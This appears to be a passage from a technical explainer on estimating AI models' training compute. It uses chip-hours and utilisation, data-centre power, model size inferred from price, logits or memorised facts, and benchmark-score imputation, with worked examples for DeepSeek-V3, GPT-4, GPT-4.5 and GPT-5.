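Published utilisation figures vary widely. Epoch AI collected examples ranging from 25 per cent for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to 56.5 per cent for Google's LaMDA. A team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that was trying to maximise utilisation reached between 43 and 52 per cent. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models. All of these ranges are based on little data. When Epoch AI broke down the growth of training compute into its causes, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models, which showed a slight upward trend.

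Chips can fail often without lowering utilisation much. During the training of Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that these failures lowered utilisation by only about 1 per cent.

### Number formats

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, and typically doubles when the format goes from 16 to 8 bits. An analyst using the hardware method can therefore double or halve the result by assuming the wrong format, though the format doesn't affect the result from 6ND.

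Estimates for older models can be less certain. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for one week on a single V100. Its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's fastest circuits, and Epoch AI thinks this could change the estimate by a factor of four. Errors can also come from Nvidia's data sheets, where some of the listed speeds assume that many of the weights are zero. Epoch AI considers this assumption relevant only for running a finished model.

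Many developers now mix number formats within a training run. DeepSeek did most of the heavy multiplication for DeepSeek-V3 in an 8-bit format called FP8. It kept attention, the final vocabulary layer and a few other sensitive parts in longer formats, such as the 16-bit BF16, to keep training stable.

### DeepSeek-V3 from its hardware

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. That equals 54 days, which fits DeepSeek's statement that pretraining took less than two months. The chip-hour total is also exactly what you get by multiplying DeepSeek's figure of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens by the 14.8 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek may therefore have multiplied a typical rate by the number of tokens instead of adding up logged hours, in which case the total might leave out some interruptions.

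Zhao and colleagues report that each chip averaged 385 TFLOP/s, or 38.94 per cent of its 16-bit peak, so that peak must be about 989 TFLOP/s. At this speed, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations in the time. At twice the speed, the theoretical peak for 8-bit numbers, they could have performed 1.9 × 10^25. Dividing the two operation counts by these limits gives the implied utilisation:

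| Number format assumed for peak speed | Peak speed | Utilisation, using 6ND (3.3 × 10^24) | Utilisation, with attention (3.7 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 TFLOP/s | 34.6% | 39.0% |
| 8-bit | 1,978 TFLOP/s | 17.3% | 19.5% |

The same run therefore had a utilisation of 39 per cent if all the work is assumed to be at 16 bits, or 19.5 per cent if it is assumed to be at 8. DeepSeek used both formats. Counting attention and the final layer against the 16-bit peak, and the rest against the 8-bit peak, gives a utilisation of about 22 per cent.

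The method for counting attention also affects the figure. Zhao and colleagues give a second utilisation, 43.73 per cent, which includes the half of the attention work that the software can skip. Combining it with the 16-bit peak would overstate the compute by 12 per cent.

If DeepSeek had published its chip-hours but not its utilisation, an analyst might have assumed the usual 30 to 50 per cent. With the 16-bit peak, the estimate would run from 2.8 to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which includes the right answer. With the 8-bit peak, it would run from 5.7 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and even the lowest value would be about 50 per cent too high. An analyst who knew that DeepSeek had trained in FP8 might well have chosen the 8-bit peak. But a utilisation figure is only useful with the peak speed used to calculate it, and the usual range comes mostly from runs in 16-bit formats.

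Erben and colleagues accept a similar overestimate when monitoring tools cannot separate two jobs that share a chip and use different formats. In that case they suggest using the peak of the shortest format, since a regulator would rather count too much than too little.

The utilisation of 39.0 per cent in the table matches DeepSeek's own figure of 38.94 per cent. This shows that DeepSeek's tokens, chip-hours and speed are consistent with one another, but not that its count of operations is right. Developers usually calculate utilisation by counting the operations a model needs and dividing by what the chips could have done, so putting that utilisation into the hardware formula returns the original count. An independent check needs a utilisation figure from other runs, which brings back the uncertainty.

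### How errors multiply

Both methods multiply several numbers, so the errors in those numbers multiply too. Suppose an analyst knows a model's active parameters to within 5 per cent and its tokens to within 10 per cent, and allows another 10 per cent for attention and other omissions. If all three figures are too low by the full amount, the true compute is 1.05 × 1.10 × 1.10 ≈ 1.27 times the estimate.

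That is the worst case. If the errors are independent, some will probably cancel. The usual way to combine small independent errors is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. Here that is √(5² + 10² + 10²) = 15, so the estimate is accurate to about 15 per cent.

Suppose an analyst using the hardware method knows the chip-hours to within 5 per cent and the peak speed exactly, but knows only that utilisation was between 30 and 50 per cent. The best guess for utilisation is about 39 per cent, which could be wrong by a factor of 1.29 either way. Adding the error in the chip-hours, again assuming the errors are independent, raises this factor only to 1.30. (For errors this large, the calculation uses the logarithms of the factors.) Better chip records would therefore hardly improve the estimate, whereas an accurate figure for utilisation would reduce the error to about 5 per cent.

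If the number format is also unknown, the range becomes much wider. For a run with DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours, the lowest estimate would assume 30 per cent utilisation and the 16-bit peak. The highest would assume 50 per cent utilisation and the 8-bit peak, and would be 3.3 times the lowest.

The calculation is unreliable if the errors have a common cause. An analyst who mistakes a small version of a model for a large one will probably overestimate both its parameters and its tokens, so the errors won't cancel.

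Epoch AI allows for such problems by giving its estimates broad confidence grades. Its best grade, "Confident", means there is a 90 per cent chance that the true value is within a factor of three of the estimate. "Likely" allows a factor of ten and "Speculative" a factor of about 31. An estimate based on known hardware and an assumed utilisation still counts as Confident. Most of the errors worked out here would be well within a factor of three, but the error from using total parameters for DeepSeek-V3 would be larger.

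### Which method is better?

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually depends on a guess about utilisation. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3 support this preference. The crudest count of its operations was about 11 per cent below the detailed one, while a reasonable guess about utilisation could have made the hardware estimate wrong by a quarter in either direction, and using the wrong number format could have made the error much larger. When Epoch AI had enough information to use both methods on the same model, the results differed by a factor of 1.7 at most. It made this comparison for only a few models, all from developers that had published an unusual amount of information.

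Erben and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for regulators and recommend the hardware method. A regulator can demand records of chip use, so it doesn't have to guess the utilisation. Developers also tend to regard the architecture and dataset size as more sensitive than their chip use, which a cloud provider could help to confirm. With 100,000 chips, some hardware may fail every half hour, so Erben and colleagues would let developers submit averages instead of a log for every chip.

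The hardware method also has an advantage in reinforcement learning. When a model generates an attempt at a problem, it uses only forward passes, which take about 2N operations per token. To count these operations, an analyst needs the number of tokens generated, including those in attempts the developer discarded, and developers rarely publish that number. Chip-hours already include these operations. They also include everything else that ran on the same chips, so they are less useful when a rule counts some kinds of training and excludes others.

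Before training begins, counting operations works better than estimating from hardware, because the developer knows the planned size of the model and dataset but can only predict how well the chips will perform. Erben and colleagues suggest applying 6ND to each stage of training and comparing the result with the hardware estimate. They recommend a detailed count that accounts for the architecture, passage length and training procedure if the two estimates differ substantially.

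## How is compute estimated when the developer says nothing?

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Outsiders have compared all three anyway, using news reports, satellite photographs, prices and guesses about the company's motives. Most of this evidence concerns the chips used for training or the money spent on them. Other methods estimate the model's size from its price, speed or answers, and an analyst then has to guess how much text the developer trained it on.

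### GPT-4 from its reported chips

The usual estimate for GPT-4 starts from a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Transformer, an AI news site, has repeated. According to this report, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At their peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, that many chips could perform 6.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, or 6.7 × 10^25 in 100. The rest depends on utilisation:

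| Utilisation | 90 days | 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 30% | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 2.4 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| 60% | 3.6 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |

Epoch AI also estimates GPT-4's training compute from the hardware and the length of the run, and gets 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. With the reported chips and dates, this implies a utilisation of about a third. If the reported details are right, GPT-4 almost certainly passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because utilisation would have to fall to about 16 per cent for the total to be below the threshold.

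The report may be wrong, though, which is a bigger risk than anything in the table. On its methods page, Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" estimate, because the inputs come from second-hand reporting. Taken literally, that grade's error factor of 31 would mean a range from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That range seems too wide for a run whose chip count and length were reported, and Epoch AI's own list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives the same estimate a better grade, "Low-precision".

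### The most a developer could have used

If nobody has reported which chips trained a model, an analyst can set an upper limit on its training compute from the developer's total stock of chips. Transformer put OpenAI's stock at about 500,000 chips in 2025. If they were all Nvidia H100s, each would have a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second. A single four-month run using all of them at 40 per cent utilisation would reach about 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

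A strict upper limit uses the highest plausible value for every input. With the 8-bit peak, 50 per cent utilisation and a run of 165 days, the limit rises to about 7 × 10^27 FLOP. It would be higher still if some of the chips were newer and faster than the H100.

Such a limit can rule out very large claims, but it still allows a wide range of estimates. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining if OpenAI had kept increasing compute about a hundredfold with each generation. That is below either limit, but it would have taken half of OpenAI's chips for four months, when the company needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

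A real training run probably uses far less compute than the limit, judging by OpenAI's spending. In 2024, final training runs took less than a tenth of the company's $5 billion computing budget for research and development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on computing to answer requests, which lowers the share of final runs to about 7 per cent of all its computing spending. One run can take a larger share while it lasts, but an analyst who used the limit as an estimate could easily be ten times too high.

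### GPT-4.5 from a cluster and a bill

For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had evidence about a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. Using satellite images and another analyst's estimate, it put the training cluster at between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s. It thinks the run lasted 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so Epoch AI sees a one-in-five chance that the true value is outside it.

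Epoch AI used these figures to estimate the cost of the run, but the same figures also give an estimate of its compute. Assuming the chips ran at 30 to 50 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, the middle of each range gives about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the errors are independent, the combined range is 1.4 to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of chips.

A remark by Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, fits this estimate. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes on the model, quotes Tootoonchian as saying that OpenAI was "aiming for another 10x jump". Ten times the estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, although Tootoonchian may not have been talking about compute alone.

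In the same remark, Tootoonchian said that no single cluster had enough computing power, so OpenAI had to train the model on several at once. If some of those clusters were outside Goodyear, an analyst who counted only the chips there would underestimate the compute used. This problem will probably grow as developers spread training over more sites.

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives a different figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which it inferred from benchmark scores. This is only a quarter of the cluster-based estimate. For the lower figure to be right, the chips would have to have run at about 10 per cent utilisation, or 21 per cent even with the smallest cluster and the shortest run. The cluster-based estimate is more believable. GPT-4.5 was also weak in some areas for its size, which would lower a figure inferred from scores. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told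 Transformer that OpenAI probably thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic.

An analyst who knows what a training run cost can divide that by the hourly price of a chip to get chip-hours. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, based on the model's known training cost and prices from Scaleway, a cloud provider.

The weakness of this method is that the price of compute is uncertain. Large customers negotiate discounts and rarely reveal them, so Epoch AI assumes OpenAI pays between $1.50 and $3 per H100-hour. An analyst who assumed $3 when the company paid $1.50 would estimate half the true compute. The reported cost can be just as uncertain. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which Epoch AI estimated between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. It may also be unclear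 whether a reported sum covers only the final run or includes failed runs and experiments.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reaches its conclusion by working out what OpenAI had reason to do, without a chip count for GPT-5.

Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models then made it worthwhile to use more compute for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its hypothetical example, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could have achieved similar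 performance. Epoch AI calls the factor of ten a rough estimate because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

This explains how OpenAI could have beaten GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it chose to use less. It could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5, or kept training a smaller model until it had used as much compute in total. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time, the post-training data and the computing power for experiments, all of which matter more with a larger model. Anthropic's models were ahead in coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since November 2023. On this account, OpenAI therefore post-trained a smaller model as far as it could and released it in August 2025.

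Epoch AI says that the exact numbers are uncertain but that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more compute than GPT-5 in its final training run. When it includes experiments, Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop, because The Information reported projections that OpenAI's research computing budget would nearly double to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch notes that the comparison could change if OpenAI used a larger model to generate training data for GPT-5 and an analyst counted the compute used to train that model.

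The conclusion depends heavily on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did. Suppose GPT-5's pretraining took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o. Reaching the middle estimate for GPT-4.5 would then have required another 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP of post-training, about 400 per cent of the pretraining compute. For OpenAI's reasoning models up to early 2025, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took only 1 to 30 per cent of the base model's compute. But if this kind of training kept growing tenfold about every four months, it would go from 30 to 400 per cent of pretraining in under five months.

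So the arithmetic does not rule out a GPT-5 that used more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's case that it used less depends on its judgement that OpenAI could not expand post-training that quickly in practice. That judgement is plausible, and Epoch AI only has to establish which model used more, which is easier than estimating the compute of either. But the conclusion is still an inference about a company's constraints, and a leaked chip count could overturn it.

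### From electricity to chips

A company can keep its chip orders secret, but it can't easily hide a building that uses as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its staff turn satellite images and building permits into estimates of computing power. They identify the cooling equipment, estimate how much heat it can remove, and work out how much power the computers inside can draw. The number of chips then follows from this formula:

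chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling. Server overhead covers the other parts of a server, such as its processors and memory, and IT overhead covers equipment outside the AI servers.

A permit confirms part of Epoch AI's estimate for Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. In a satellite image of one building, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The permit gives the flow of cooling water, which converts to about 212 MW.

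For the whole site, Epoch AI estimates 237 MW of IT power. An H100 draws 700 watts. In Nvidia's standard eight-chip server, the other parts raise this by a factor of 1.82, and Epoch AI multiplies by another 1.14 for IT overhead:

237,000,000 ÷ (700 × 1.82 × 1.14) ≈ 163,000 H100s

Google actually uses four types of its own chips there, and Epoch AI estimates that their combined speed equals that of 199,000 H100s. An analyst who knew the power but assumed the wrong chip would therefore have underestimated the speed by about 18 per cent. OpenAI's chips come mostly from Nvidia, so Epoch AI assumes that the mix OpenAI adds each year matches the mix Nvidia sold that year.

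If Google used the whole site for one 100-day training run at 40 per cent of peak 16-bit performance, it could reach about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. Nobody outside the company knows whether it has done so. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this "speculative", and the company could be using the chips to answer search queries. When one company rents a data centre to another, the contract is often secret too.

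The power estimates are fairly good. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It prefers to combine several sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 MW for total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Misidentifying equipment can cause large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, so the model doesn't work on them. Epoch AI also thinks its database covers only about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent, so the site of a secret training run may well not be in it.

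### Model size from speed and price

When there is no evidence about the chips, an analyst can try to estimate the number of parameters and use 6ND. One clue is the speed at which the model generates text. To produce a token, the chips must read all the model's active parameters from memory. If a server can read 20 trillion bytes a second and the model generates 100 tokens a second for one customer, the server can read at most 200 billion bytes per token. If each parameter takes up one byte, the model has at most 200 billion active parameters.

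Faster serving software can make this calculated limit too low. In one common technique, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. If the large model accepts three drafted tokens per pass on average, the limit in the example rises to 600 billion. Storing each parameter in half a byte would double that. An outsider usually doesn't know which techniques a company uses or how many chips it runs the model on.

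Price is a clue to a model's size because larger models cost more to run. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. *GPT 4.5* attributes the difference to the model's size. A gap of ten to fifteen times is hard to explain any other way, but the price ratio is a poor guide to the parameter ratio. OpenAI could have set the price high to discourage use of a model it had too few chips to serve.

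Guessing the developer's profit margin adds another source of error. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI kept about 30 per cent of its revenue from GPT-5 after paying for the computing to run it, while ordinary software companies keep 70 to 80 per cent. At a 30 per cent margin, a dollar of revenue covers 70 cents of computing, and at 75 per cent it covers only 25 cents. Assuming the wrong one of these margins would put the estimate off by a factor of 2.8, before any error from assumptions about the hardware or how many requests the company processes together.

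### Model size from output probabilities

Some companies used to let customers see the probabilities a model gave to possible next tokens. A model calculates these probabilities from a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. The width limits how many independent ways the probabilities can vary across prompts, so a researcher who collects enough of them can work out the width.

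*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) tests this on GPT-3.5-turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, using nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities. The results implied a width of at most about 4,650. The true figure may well be 4,096, a common width, because a few hundred corrupted outputs would explain the excess. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so the paper suggests that GPT-3.5-turbo has a similar number of active parameters.

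That last step is a guess, since width alone doesn't determine the number of layers, or the number of experts in a sparse (mixture-of-experts) model. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 61 layers (L) and a width (d) of 7,168, the standard formula 12Ld² gives about 38 billion parameters. This is close to the model's 37 billion active parameters, so it would give a good estimate of training compute, but it misses the other 634 billion parameters. The agreement is partly luck, because the model's design is far from standard.

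Companies now reveal less through their APIs. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) reports a method designed for these restrictions. On 32 open models, its estimates of width were wrong by 23 per cent on average. They were exact for four models and within 10 per cent for twelve. If the number of layers is known, the parameter count grows with the square of the width, so overestimating the width by 23 per cent makes the parameter count about 50 per cent too high.

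### Model size from what a model remembers

Each parameter can store only a few bits of information, so a model that stores more facts probably has more parameters. Two studies in 2026 used this relationship to estimate the size of closed models.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) gave models short fragments from 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet* and the Bible, and asked for the next word. Almost every developer trains on these texts, so differences in accuracy should mostly reflect size. Nikolić fitted a curve to 19 open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, all of which use every parameter for each token. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size.

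The size of sparse models was much harder to estimate. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has a trillion parameters, but the curve's estimate was only 198 billion. For sparse models, Nikolić therefore gives only a lower bound, which is the higher of half the curve's estimate and the size of the largest ordinary model that the sparse one clearly beat. Across 16 sparse models, these bounds were 11 to 86 per cent of the listed sizes.

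Nikolić counts all 16 bounds as correct, but one appears to be slightly too high. The study lists WizardLM-2 8x22B at 176 billion parameters, which is eight times 22 billion. The model's experts share their other layers, so its real total is about 141 billion, below the bound of 151 billion.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from its recall of obscure facts, such as when a little-known museum opened or what a computer scientist works on. Li used 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty and fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 16 percentage points. For models left out of the fit, the size estimate was typically off by a factor of 1.48, and the 90 per cent range was a factor of 3.2 either way. Recall followed total parameters more closely than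 active ones.

An advantage of this test is that it doesn't seem to go out of date. Among models of the same size, newer ones scored no better on it than older ones, whereas scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month.

The estimates for the largest closed models are very uncertain. Li puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, but only two of the open models used in the fit have more than a trillion parameters. Li subtracted points for wrong answers in an earlier version, but dropped the penalty after other researchers showed that its size greatly affected the results for leading models. Li also found that different penalties fitted the open models about equally well but changed the estimates for closed models by a factor of two or three.

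Both studies cover some of the same closed models. All figures are in billions of parameters, and Li's estimates for the two Claude models are for versions that reason before answering:

| Model | Nikolić: lower bound | Nikolić: estimate from the curve | Li: estimate | Li: 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 111 | 122 | 2,200 | 677–6,900 |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 | 163 | 1,100 | 334–3,400 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 | 563 | 766 | 240–2,500 |
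| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 | 866 | 1,600 | 503–5,100 |

Nikolić's lower bounds are consistent with Li's estimates but do little to narrow them. The two studies also give conflicting size rankings. Nikolić's curve implies that Sonnet 4.6 is more than four times the size of GPT-4.1, while Li's line implies that GPT-4.1 is almost three times the size of Sonnet 4.6.

Differences in training could explain this. Claude models often decline to answer when unsure, which lowers their scores in Li's test. Li's estimate for Claude Opus fell from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more refusals rather than a smaller model. Similarly, training a model not to recite books, perhaps for copyright reasons, would lower its result in Nikolić's test.

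Another, more basic problem is that a model may store a fact and fail to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (2026) found that leading models store rare facts almost as often as popular ones but have more trouble recalling them. Li's results show how much this can affect size estimates. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.3 points higher when it reasoned before answering, which makes the same model look twelve times larger on Li's line.

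A model's recall of a fact also depends on how often the fact appears in its training data. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), model size and the frequency of a topic together explained only about 60 per cent of the variation in recall among 16 ordinary models. A developer that filtered obscure web pages out of its data could make a large model look small.

### From parameters to compute

Calculating compute with 6ND requires the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, so even an exact total parameter count is not enough. The share of parameters that are active varies widely. It is about 4 per cent in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and 16 per cent in one version of Baidu's ERNIE 4.5.

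Analysts usually guess the number of training tokens from open models of the same period. The number of tokens per parameter varies widely, partly because developers often train small models on far more text than they need to, since small models are cheaper to serve. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 39 tokens per parameter and DeepSeek trained V3 on 400 per active parameter, but both used about 15 trillion tokens in total. For those two models, at least, guessing the total would have been much more accurate than guessing the ratio.

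GPT-4.1 shows how the errors build up. Li's estimate is 2.2 trillion parameters. If 8 per cent of them are active and OpenAI trained the model on 20 trillion tokens, then:

6 × (0.08 × 2.2 × 10^12) × (20 × 10^12) = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose the active share is between 4 and 16 per cent and the number of training tokens is between 10 and 40 trillion. Combining these ranges with Li's, and again assuming independent errors, gives 4.6 × 10^24 to 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP, excluding post-training. The highest value is 21 times the lowest, and the range is too wide to show whether GPT-4.1 passed the EU threshold.

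Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.1 was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but gives no specific figure. Its reasons are that GPT-4.1 outperformed GPT-4.5 and that OpenAI had more hardware by the time it released GPT-4.1. Epoch makes similar judgements about several reasoning and video models. It thinks another 22 models were each trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, but can't confidently rule out that they used more.

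## Can training compute be read off benchmark scores?

When an analyst has no usable evidence about a model's chips, cost or size, the model's test scores may be the only evidence left. Models with more training compute usually score higher, so the analyst can roughly estimate compute from scores, a method called benchmark imputation. Epoch AI used this method to estimate 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, the figure that looked too low given the evidence from the data centre.

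### The procedure

Epoch AI describes roughly these steps:

1. Collect reference models, meaning models with known training compute and known benchmark scores. Epoch AI's examples include Llama 3 and Mistral Large.
2. For each benchmark, fit a curve of score against compute.
3. On each curve, find the point that matches the unknown model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Combine the results from the different benchmarks.
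5. Leave out some of the scores, repeat the calculation, and check that the answer stays reasonable.
6. Adjust the answer for anything else known about the developer's computing resources.

The word "known" in the first step is slightly too strong, because Epoch AI's own training compute figure for Mistral Large is an estimate based on what the model cost to train.

The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that is flat where models are too weak to do the test, steep in the middle, and flat again near the top. If x is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute, so that 10^25 FLOP gives x = 25, the curve is:

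score = L + (U − L) ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

L is the floor, U is the ceiling, m is the value of x at which the score is halfway between them, and k sets the steepness. The floor is about 25 per cent on a test with four options per question, because a model can guess. The ceiling can be below 100 per cent because some tests contain errors, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Rearranging the formula gives the compute for a given score:

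x = m + (1 ÷ k) × ln((score − L) ÷ (U − score))

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer releases Model X without revealing its compute, and an analyst has fitted curves for four tests. On the science test, Model X scores 73 per cent. The floor is 25 and the ceiling 97, so the fraction in the formula is 48 ÷ 24 = 2. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, which makes x = 24.5 + 0.69 = 25.19, or about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The table, in which every number is invented, gives the results for all four tests and what they would have been if Model X had scored two points lower or higher.

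| Test | L | U | m | k | Score | Implied compute | Score 2 points lower | Score 2 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 25 | 97 | 24.5 | 1.0 | 73 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 100 | 26.0 | 0.8 | 40 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Reading | 25 | 97 | 22.5 | 1.0 | 94 | 4.3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 5.8 × 10^26 |
| Programming | 0 | 100 | 27.5 | 1.2 | 3 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

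The reading test is nearly useless here because two more points would multiply the compute estimate by 13, and a model can easily gain or lose two points by luck on a test of 200 questions. The programming test has the same problem because its score is near the floor. The curve is almost flat near the floor and ceiling, so a wide range of compute gives almost the same score. The slope is k(score − L)(U − score) ÷ (U − L). For Model X, this is 16 points per tenfold increase in compute on the science test but only 2.9 on the reading test. At exactly 97 per cent on reading, the formula for estimating compute divides by zero.

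The analyst should therefore rely mostly on science and mathematics. If all four scores are equally noisy, the usual rule is to average the values of x, weighting each by the square of the slope. That gives 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Leaving out the reading test barely changes the result, but leaving out mathematics lowers it to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the estimate depends heavily on the mathematics score.

Suppose the analyst then learns that the developer had only 4,000 H100 chips and trained for 90 days. Even at 50 per cent of their peak 16-bit throughput, those chips could have performed only 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The analyst would have to lower the estimate and ask why Model X scored so well for its compute.

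### How closely scores follow compute

The sigmoid comes from Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), which predicted scores from compute rather than compute from scores. The study gathered results for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, covering a 100,000-fold range of compute. It fitted curves to the smaller models' results and used those curves to predict the larger models' scores on two broad collections of tasks, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU. Predictions for models with up to ten times more compute were wrong by 6 percentage points on average.

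The errors grew as the researchers predicted further ahead. Curves fitted only to weak models did badly, because their scores give little indication of when the steep rise will begin. Single tasks were also harder to predict than the collections, which is a good reason to combine many benchmarks. More than half of the tasks had errors below 10 per cent, but some, particularly multiple-choice tasks, had much larger ones. All of these models came out before the first reasoning models, so the error of 6 points may not hold for newer models.

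Dividing an error in the score by the slope of the curve gives the error in compute, in orders of magnitude. According to Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, scores on GPQA Diamond rise by about 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP, so a score 6 points off the curve would make the compute estimate wrong by a factor of 3.2. On MATH Level 5, where the slope is about 17 points, the factor would be 2.3, although the scores there are more scattered.

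The 2023 study also adjusted for the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Its "scaled compute" is the compute needed to reach the same prediction error with the best balance. A model trained on far more text than that balance calls for has used more compute than a well-balanced model with the same scores, so imputing its compute from well-balanced reference models would give too low a figure.

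### Why old curves give figures that are too high

A bigger problem is that methods improve. The curve gives the compute that the reference models would have needed to reach a score, and a newer model usually needs less. Averaging over more benchmarks doesn't help, because better methods raise scores on most of them. Leaving out scores and repeating the calculation doesn't help either if all the reference models are old.

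Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a company that trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. According to the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, reaching the same performance would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company concludes that its methods have become about three times more efficient. An outsider who knew only the 2025 curve and the new model's performance would estimate its training compute at 10^26 FLOP, which is too high by the same factor.

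If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year and the reference models are t years older than the unknown one, imputation overstates compute by a factor of g^t. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of g is 6. At that rate, imputation would overstate compute sixfold if the reference models were one year older, and by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, if they were six months older.

To get this rate, Ho and colleagues gave each model a single capability score based on many benchmarks, the approach behind the ECI. Within three families of Llama models, the score rose by 0.168 on average for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among the most capable models, the score expected at a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 a year. One year of better methods therefore raised the score as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

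That figure rests on only twelve Llama models, four in each family. The Llama 2 models alone give a rate of 4, while the Llama 3.1 models give 20, and the full range is from 1 to 50. Other ways of analysing the same data gave central estimates from 2.7 to 20. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who also led the benchmark study, guesses 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. The size of the bias depends heavily on which rate is right:

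| Yearly efficiency gain | Curve 3 months old | 6 months old | 1 year old | 2 years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.2× too high | 1.4× | 2× | 4× |
| 6× | 1.6× | 2.4× | 6× | 36× |
| 10× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 10× | 100× |
| 50× | 2.7× | 7.1× | 50× | 2,500× |

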